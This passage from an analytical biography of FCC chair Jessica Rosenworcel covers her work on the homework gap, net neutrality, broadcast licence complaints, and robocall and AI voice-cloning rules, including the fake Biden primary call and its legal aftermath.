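As chair, Rosenworcel was finally able to act on the homework gap, first with money from Congress. The pandemic relief law of March 2021 gave the FCC about $7 billion for the Emergency Connectivity Fund. Schools and libraries used it to buy laptops, tablets, Wi-Fi hotspots and internet service for people to use off-site. Unlike E-Rate, the fund could clearly pay for a connection in a pupil's home, but it was temporary and closed in June 2024.

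She then tried to make part of this support permanent through E-Rate. In October 2023, after Gomez had joined, the commission ruled that E-Rate could pay for Wi-Fi on school buses, which Rosenworcel had proposed in 2018. In July 2024 it let schools and libraries use the programme to lend hotspots. Carr and Simington voted against both measures.

The disagreement was mostly about the law. Congress had told the FCC to support advanced services for "classrooms" and libraries, and Carr argued that buses and homes were neither. He added that Congress had needed a separate law to pay for home connections during the pandemic, and that this law had expired. Rosenworcel thought the purpose was to support education, which now continued outside school buildings, and pointed out that the hotspots would fit within E-Rate's existing budget. Carr's point about the pandemic law is strong, though Congress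 could also have passed it simply to provide more money quickly.

The Senate voted in May 2025 to overturn the hotspot rules, and in September 2025 Carr's commission voted 2–1 to end E-Rate support for both hotspots and school-bus Wi-Fi.

### Net neutrality again

Rosenworcel announced her plan to bring back the net neutrality rules the day after Gomez took office. On 25 April 2024 the three Democrats voted to move broadband back to Title II and restore the bans on blocking, throttling and paid prioritisation. Carr and Simington dissented.

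In her *Statement of Chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel* (2024), she still wanted to stop internet companies from favouring some traffic, but she spent more time than in 2015 on what else the FCC could not do without Title II. It could require reports when long-distance telephone service failed but not when broadband did. It had barred Chinese state-affiliated carriers from offering telephone service but could not stop them from offering broadband. It also could not investigate when firefighters in Santa Clara County, California, told her that a provider had slowed the connection in one of their command vehicles during an emergency. She ruled out regulating prices.

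Carr made the main case against the order in his *Oral Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr* (2024). He said that none of the disasters people predicted in 2017 had happened, and that fixed internet speeds had since risen by 430 percent while real prices had fallen by about 9 percent. He said the companies that had actually blocked things were Facebook, Google, Apple and the old Twitter, which the order did not cover. He thought the security arguments were a pretext, because other departments already had the necessary powers. He also argued that the FCC had adopted Title II in 2015 only because President Obama pressed Wheeler to, and that Democrats had felt bound to it ever since.

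The lack of disasters is good evidence against the most dramatic predictions of 2017. It is weaker evidence that rules were unnecessary, since California and other states had their own by then and, as Rosenworcel pointed out, providers were following them. Faster speeds and lower prices could have had many causes. Rosenworcel was no more careful about cause and effect when she said, without giving figures, that investment had been higher under the old rules than after the repeal.

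The order ultimately failed on legal grounds. Communications Daily's *Net Neutrality Rules 'Court Approved,' Rosenworcel Says* (2024) reported that after the vote Rosenworcel called the rules "court tested and court approved" and was confident that judges would uphold them. A court had upheld almost the same rules in 2016 under the Chevron doctrine, which required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law even if they would have read it differently. The same court had used the same doctrine to uphold most of Pai's repeal. The 2016 ruling therefore showed that the FCC's reading was permissible, not that it was the best one.

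The Supreme Court overruled Chevron in June 2024, two months after the vote, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now had to decide for themselves what a law meant. The justices had heard the case in January, so the ruling was not a complete surprise. A lottery sent the companies' challenges to the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court in Ohio, which suspended the order on 1 August, and the rules never took effect.

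Three judges set the order aside on 2 January 2025, in the Sixth Circuit's *In re MCP No. 185* (2025). They started from two definitions in the Communications Act:

- Telecommunications means sending information of the user's choosing between points the user specifies, "without change in the form or content".
- An information service means offering "a capability" for acquiring, storing, retrieving or using information, among other things, by means of telecommunications.

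The FCC argued that a broadband company only carries data, as a telephone company carries a call, while websites supply the information. The judges disagreed, reasoning that a broadband company sells customers the ability to retrieve and use what is on those websites, which makes its product an information service. They reached a similar result for mobile broadband and concluded that the FCC had no authority to impose the rules. They wrote that applying *Loper Bright* "means we can end the FCC's vacillations".

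Carr had predicted the same result for a different reason. He expected the courts to say that a question this important needed clear authorisation from Congress, and the judges who suspended the order in August had agreed. The Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) explains that the judges who wrote the final opinion did not need that argument because they considered the statute's text plain enough.

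The long vacancy may have contributed to the defeat. If the Senate had confirmed Sohn in early 2022, the FCC could have restored the rules that year, and a court might have reviewed them while Chevron still applied. Even then, Carr would probably have repealed them in 2025, as Pai did in 2017. But the ruling did more lasting damage to Rosenworcel's side than a repeal would have, because a future Democratic majority at the FCC cannot easily reverse it. She responded by asking Congress to put net neutrality into law.

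The full Sixth Circuit declined to rehear the case. In August 2025 the advocacy groups that had defended the order decided not to seek Supreme Court review, as Free Press' *Public-Interest Groups Decline to Seek Supreme Court Review* (2025) announced. Carr had already removed the defunct rules from the books, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Carr Eliminates Already Defunct Net Neutrality Regulations* (2025). State rules survived, and the FCC probably cannot override them, because federal appeals courts have held that the agency may not displace state regulation in an area where it has no authority of its own.

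### Broadcast licences and her departure

During the 2024 campaign, Donald Trump called for ABC, CBS and NBC to lose their licences over their coverage. The FCC licenses individual television stations, not networks, but the big networks own stations in the largest cities, so a threat to those licences is a threat to the networks. Rosenworcel answered that the FCC would not revoke a licence because a candidate disliked what a station broadcast. In October, Florida officials threatened stations that were showing a political advertisement about abortion. Rosenworcel called such threats "dangerous" in the FCC's *Chairwoman Rosenworcel on First Amendment Threats to Florida Broadcast Stations* (2024).

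Trump won and chose Carr as the next chair. On 21 November Rosenworcel announced that she would leave on inauguration day. On 16 January 2025 she had the four pending complaints about television stations dismissed.

The Center for American Rights, a conservative group, had made three of the four filings. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), it alleged that ABC's Philadelphia station had shown a presidential debate biased towards Kamala Harris, that CBS's New York station had distorted the news through the editing of a *60 Minutes* interview with her, and that NBC's New York station had broken the equal-time rule for candidates by showing her on *Saturday Night Live*. In the fourth, the Media and Democracy Project opposed the licence of Fox's Philadelphia station because of Fox News's false claims about the 2020 election. It argued that the Dominion voting-machine lawsuit had shown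 that Rupert and Lachlan Murdoch lacked the character the law requires of a licence holder.

Rosenworcel accepted that the cases differed in facts and law, but wrote in the Benton Institute's *FCC Chairwoman Rosenworcel Acts to Preserve First Amendment* (2025) that each was an attempt to "weaponize the licensing authority of the FCC". Stelter, in *Outgoing FCC chair rejects high-profile TV petitions as attempt to ‘weaponize’ government*, expected the decision to disappoint activists on the left as well as the right. The Fox case was the only one in which a judge had already found the statements at issue, which were about Dominion, to be false. But they were made on a cable channel, which needs no FCC licence. If Rosenworcel had let the case against Fox go ahead while dismissing the other three, it would also have been much harder to present her decision as a matter of principle.

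She left on 20 January. Two days later Carr's staff reinstated the complaints against the ABC, CBS and NBC stations. They said the FCC had dismissed the complaints "prematurely based on an insufficient investigatory record", as Communications Daily's *Complaints Against Network-Owned Stations Reinstated* (2025) reported. They did not reverse the dismissal of the Fox petition, according to TheWrap's *Complaints of Bias, ‘News Distortion’ Against CBS, ABC and NBC Reinstated*.

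In April 2026 Carr went further and ordered an early review of the licences of all eight stations that ABC owns, which were not due for renewal until 2028 at the earliest. The FCC cited the company's diversity policies. ABC said the real reason was that the administration disliked its programmes, including Jimmy Kimmel's late-night show. In his defence, Carr said that broadcasters get free use of airwaves worth billions of dollars and must serve the public interest in return (Noveck, 2026, *FCC chairman defends actions against ABC*).

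ABC sued in August. On 25 November a federal district judge, Loren AliKhan, temporarily blocked the review and found that ABC was likely to prove that the FCC had retaliated against it for protected speech. "This is not a close case," she wrote (Commander, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*). The ruling supports Rosenworcel's view that using licences to punish coverage violates the First Amendment, although it is preliminary and concerns a different case from the ones Rosenworcel had dismissed. Carr says the FCC will appeal (Butts, 2026, *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss*).

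## Robocalls and artificial intelligence in her work, 2015 to 2026

Rosenworcel's work on artificial intelligence grew out of her work on robocalls, calls that a machine places automatically or that use a recorded or artificial voice. Unwanted calls were the most common consumer complaint to the FCC, and she had dealt with them for years before anyone could clone a voice cheaply. The main law against robocalls is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, or TCPA. With some exceptions, it bans calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice unless the person called has agreed to them. It also restricts calls to mobile phones from an "automatic telephone dialing system", or autodialer.

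### Robocalls before AI

In June 2015 Rosenworcel voted for most of an order in which Wheeler's FCC confirmed that phone companies could offer call blocking and that people could withdraw their consent to robocalls in any reasonable way. The FCC also defined an autodialer so broadly that critics thought it covered every smartphone. A federal appeals court threw out that definition in 2018, and in 2021 the Supreme Court adopted a much narrower one. Most modern dialling equipment fell outside it, so the TCPA's separate restriction on artificial and prerecorded voices became more important.

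In June 2019 Pai's FCC told phone companies they could block suspected robocalls by default. Rosenworcel objected that the companies could still charge for the blocking, and she wrote to the largest of them asking for free tools.

In March 2021, two months after becoming acting chair, Rosenworcel set up a Robocall Response Team of 51 staff from six parts of the agency. The same day, the FCC announced a $225 million fine against Texas telemarketers who had made about a billion calls with false caller ID. Such fines may go uncollected, because the FCC cannot sue to collect them and relies on the Justice Department to do it. Rosenworcel repeatedly asked Congress to change that.

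Cutting off the calls worked better. In July 2022 the FCC ordered phone companies to stop carrying traffic from a group that had made billions of calls about car warranties. Rosenworcel also signed up state attorneys general, who can investigate and sue on their own, and 48 had agreements with the FCC by February 2024.

### The inquiries of 2023

Rosenworcel took her first formal steps on AI as chair in 2023. In July she spoke at a workshop on AI and communications that the FCC held with the National Science Foundation, and in August the commission opened an inquiry into how companies use the airwaves. The FCC knows who holds each licence but much less about how heavily the licensee uses the frequencies at a given time and place. The commission asked whether AI could help analyse the large amounts of data needed to find out.

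Rosenworcel was enthusiastic about radios using AI, which she thought might learn to find free frequencies and share them without a central authority deciding the best use in every location. This would have suited her earlier campaign for more Wi-Fi spectrum. Her official MIT Media Lab biography, *Jessica Rosenworcel*, still lists "optimizing spectrum with machine learning" among her work on AI, but the inquiry did not lead to a rule while she was chair.

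In the November 2023 inquiry into AI in robocalls and robotexts, the commissioners asked how criminals might use the technology to imitate people's relatives, and whether the TCPA covered it. They also asked whether AI could recognise patterns of illegal calls and stop them before a phone rang. Rosenworcel called this second use "a force for good" and thought it just as important as the first.

### How a 1991 law came to cover cloned voices

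Voice cloning uses AI to imitate a particular person's voice, usually from a short recording. Congress did not define "artificial" or "prerecorded voice" in 1991, so the FCC had to decide whether a cloned voice was either. It did so in a declaratory ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), which it adopted unanimously on 2 February 2024 and released six days later.

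The FCC reasoned that a cloned voice is artificial because no person is speaking the words, even if the voice belongs to a real person. If software plays back recorded speech, the call uses a prerecorded voice. A company also cannot avoid the law by arguing that its AI talks like a live agent. The FCC had already ruled in 2020 that a call counts as prerecorded even when a human operator chooses which clips to play, and it applied the same logic here. Nobody who commented on the inquiry opposed these conclusions, and 26 state attorneys general had asked for them.

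Once a voice counts as artificial, the existing duties follow:

- The caller needs the person's express consent beforehand, and under the FCC's rules that consent must be in writing if the call contains advertising or telemarketing.
- The message must begin by identifying who is responsible for the call.
- An advertising or telemarketing message must offer a way to opt out of further calls.

Because the FCC was interpreting existing law, the ruling took effect at once, as the law firm Cooley explained in Cooley's *FCC* (2024).

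The headline of the agency's press release, "FCC Makes AI-Generated Voices in Robocalls Illegal" (FCC, 2024), overstates the ruling. The law firm Wiley, in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), pointed out that AI-voiced calls are legal if the caller follows the rules for other artificial-voice calls. A pharmacy can use an AI voice to tell customers who have agreed to such calls that a prescription is ready. Some calls are also exempt from the consent requirement. For example, non-commercial callers, including political campaigns, can make up to three artificial-voice calls to a home landline in 30 days without consent. Rosenworcel's own statement was more accurate than the headline. She said the calls were illegal "unless callers have obtained prior express consent".

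Ignoring the ruling can be expensive. TCPA damages are $500 per violation, or up to $1,500 if the violation was wilful or knowing, according to *After McLaughlin v. McKesson* (Tifft, 2025). For example, an insurance agency that used a cloned celebrity voice to advertise to 2,000 mobile phones, once each, without consent could owe $1 million, or up to $3 million if it knew what it was doing. Someone who received three such calls could claim between $1,500 and $4,500.

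Criminals are harder to deter. Rosenworcel's main examples were grandparents who sent money because they thought a grandchild was begging for help, and political calls meant to confuse people about when and where to vote. Someone committing fraud is unlikely to ask for consent, and many illegal calls come from abroad, where American authorities struggle to find the callers. The FCC argued that people who had not consented to a call would know to be cautious about it, but that seems optimistic when the person answering is a frightened grandparent.

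The more convincing argument was that state attorneys general, who could already pursue the fraud, could now also act against the use of an AI voice without proving that anyone had been cheated.

### The fake Biden call

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call that sounded like President Biden. It urged Democrats to stay at home and "save your vote" for November, although voting in a primary does not stop anyone from voting in the general election. The caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for Biden's challenger Dean Phillips, admitted arranging the calls and said he had wanted to warn people about AI. Phillips's campaign denied any involvement.

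Commissioner Geoffrey Starks used the case to support the February ruling, and people often treat the two as cause and effect. But the FCC had opened its inquiry two months before the call, and neither of the penalties it imposed depended on the ruling:

| Who | Outcome | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Steve Kramer | $6 million FCC fine, September 2024 | Truth in Caller ID Act, for displaying a false number |
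| Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls | $1 million settlement with the FCC, August 2024 | FCC rules on authenticating caller ID |
| Steve Kramer | Acquitted on all 22 criminal charges, June 2025 | New Hampshire laws on voter suppression and impersonating a candidate |

The Truth in Caller ID Act bans using misleading caller ID to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. Kramer would still have violated it if he had used a human impressionist instead of AI.

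Lingo's case was about the system that phone companies use to vouch for a caller's number. The FCC's *Ninth Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking in CG Docket No. 17-59* (2025) explains that a company may give a call the top grade, "A", only if it knows its customer and has verified that the customer may use the number. Lingo had given Kramer's calls that grade without checking properly.

At the criminal trial, the defence argued that the primary was not a real election, because the national Democratic Party had refused to recognise it. The jury cleared Kramer of 11 felony charges of voter suppression and 11 misdemeanour charges of impersonating a candidate. The acquittal did not cancel the FCC's fine, which was a civil penalty under a different law.

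The case also shows a gap in the February ruling. Calls to mobile phones needed consent, but calls to landlines may have fallen under the exemption for non-commercial calls. The landline calls would still have broken the rule that callers must identify themselves truthfully.

### The two disclosure proposals of 2024

Rosenworcel next wanted people to be told when they were hearing or seeing something made by AI. On 22 May 2024 she sent the other commissioners a draft proposal on political advertising. The commission adopted it on 10 July, with three Democrats in favor and two Republicans against, and published it on 25 July, as reported in Communications Daily's *FCC Approves AI Political Ads NPRM on 3-2 Party Line Vote* (2024).

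Under the proposal, radio and television stations would ask anyone buying airtime for a political advertisement whether it contained AI-generated content. If it did, the station would disclose this on air and in the public file it must keep on political advertising. Cable and satellite companies would do the same for programming they originate. Rosenworcel did not propose to ban AI content. The announcement would not have indicated whether the content was misleading, so a harmless AI-generated crowd scene could have received the same label as an invented speech.

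The Republicans' first objection was to the timing. Carr (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting*, linked the proposal to an effort by the Democratic National Committee to change the rules shortly before an election. Sean Cooksey, the Republican chair of the Federal Election Commission (FEC), also condemned it as interference. The proposal could hardly have affected the 2024 campaign, and so could not protect voters in the election that had prompted it. The last comments were not due until 11 October, and by then Carr himself did not expect a rule before the vote, according to Neenan (2024), in *AI in Political Ads Rule Unlikely Before Election*.

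The objections to the FCC's authority were stronger. Cooksey argued that Congress had put the FEC, not the FCC, in charge of federal campaign law. Rosenworcel replied that the two agencies' powers complemented each other. The FEC deals with campaigns for federal office, while the FCC has long required broadcasters to disclose who pays for political advertisements, including those about state and local races. She said she only wanted to let people know when a campaign had used AI, not to decide what was true.

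Her reply was reasonable for broadcasters. However, according to a summary carried by Publicnow, the FCC acknowledged that the power it was using for them did not extend to cable operators, and it asked for other legal grounds. It also asked about the First Amendment, though it had tentatively concluded that the labels were constitutional. Communications Daily's *Carr and Former FEC Chair Question FCC Authority on AI Political Ads* (2024) reported that Carr worried the proposal could revive old FCC policies on misleading advertisements. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, saw the proposal as only a narrow update to existing disclosure rules.

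A more practical weakness was that the FCC could not apply the rule to online advertising. The same video might carry a label on television and none on YouTube, and viewers might assume the unlabeled version was genuine. Rosenworcel's side could respond that relying on state laws was also inconsistent. Nearly half the states had their own laws on AI in elections, and the FCC presented its proposal as a way to bring some uniformity, according to TV Technology's *FCC Takes First Step in Effort to Require Disclosure of AI-Generated Content*.

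The proposal on AI-generated calls caused much less trouble. The FCC adopted it on 7 August 2024 with Carr's support, and Simington backed most of it. It would require callers to tell people when a call was AI-generated. It would also protect some good uses, such as an AI voice for someone whose disability makes it hard to speak on the phone. The commissioners also asked about software that could listen for signs of fraud during a call and warn the person who had answered. Simington strongly objected to the FCC encouraging third parties to monitor private conversations.

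### What became of the ruling and the proposals

The February 2024 ruling is still in place, but it carries less weight in court. In June 2025 the Supreme Court decided *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, a case about unwanted faxes. The FCC had ruled that the TCPA did not cover faxes that people receive through an online service, and the lower courts had treated that ruling as binding. The justices held 6–3 that a district court must interpret the TCPA for itself. NCLC's *Supreme Court TCPA Ruling Restricts FCC's Power* describes the FCC's reading as now only "persuasive authority" in a private lawsuit.

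A company sued over AI calls can therefore argue that the FCC was wrong. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Why Does the TCPA Equal Chaos* (2025) suggests the argument that a voice generated from a real human's may not be "artificial". TCPAWorld's *AI Calls After McLaughlin* (2025) suggests the decision is unlikely to give companies much protection, because the statute itself requires consent.

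TCPAWorld is probably right. Rosenworcel's net neutrality order depended on a disputed reading of a technical definition, and it failed once courts no longer had to defer to the agency. Here the FCC's reading is close to the ordinary meaning of "artificial", and a federal appeals court had described an artificial voice in similar terms in 2023, before the FCC ruled. A harder case would be a live person speaking through voice-changing software, because the FCC's main reason was that no person is speaking.

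The rule on written consent has fared worse. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled that oral consent is enough for telemarketing calls with a prerecorded or artificial voice (Womble Bond Dickinson's *Fifth Circuit Rejects Application of FCC's Prior Express Written Consent Requirement*). Congress had required "prior express consent" without mentioning writing. A federal district court in Maryland agreed in March. Under these rulings, telemarketers who use an AI voice still need permission, but a recorded "yes" on the phone may now be enough.

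Neither disclosure proposal had become a rule when Rosenworcel left, and Carr's commission appears not to have acted on either. In October 2025 it proposed other robocall measures, which would require phone companies to show a verified caller name whenever they indicate that a number is genuine, and to identify calls from abroad. It also proposed dropping or simplifying some older TCPA rules. In *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (April 2026), Carr called illegal robocalls the FCC's "top consumer protection priority" and criticised phone companies that do too little to vet their customers.

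Carr has also become more interested in AI disclosure. In December 2025 he said the FCC would consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws, according to *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says* (Roy, 2025). His aim differs from Rosenworcel's, because President Trump had just signed an order to limit state regulation of AI. But Carr may now have to answer the question he asked her in 2024 about where Congress gave the FCC this authority.

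### AI at the MIT Media Lab

In mid-September 2025, Rosenworcel became executive director of the MIT Media Lab, which brings together engineers, scientists, artists and designers. She helps set its strategy with Tod Machover, the composer who is its faculty director, and runs its fundraising and communications. The job gives her influence over what the Lab supports and how it presents its work, but she is not an AI researcher and is no longer a regulator. She is also a lecturer at Stanford Law School.

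Her public remarks since then have mostly been about how technology could help people. She told White, in *A home for responsible optimists*, that people at the Lab believe in trying to "wrestle with" changing technology and work out how it can benefit humanity. In a 2026 Bloomberg interview about women's health, summarised by MIT Media Lab (2026), she said that researchers had long left women out of clinical studies, and that AI diagnostics and wireless sensors could help doctors find diseases earlier. Many of these tools were at an early stage, and she thought they would also need doctors willing to use them and insurers willing to pay.

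Rosenworcel has not publicly presented AI as a successor to the homework gap, though others have. At a Boston summit in May 2026 marking the 30th anniversary of the Telecommunications Act, the Reverend Chris Hope called AI "the next digital divide". Rosenworcel spoke more generally about learning from the 1996 law "as we design what's next", according to *ICYMI* (2026), from Senator Edward J. Markey's office.

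MIT Technology Review scheduled Rosenworcel for a 20-minute session with the writer Cory Doctorow on 30 September 2026 (*Rethinking Our Relationship with AI*, 2026). The organisers advertised a discussion of how people could harness AI "rather than the other way around", but their wording is not evidence of her opinion.

In her official statements, Rosenworcel has described three dangers of AI: fraud, the deception of voters, and people not knowing that a voice or image is artificial. The statements do not cover the larger risks that some AI researchers worry about, such as AI-assisted weapons or systems that escape human control.
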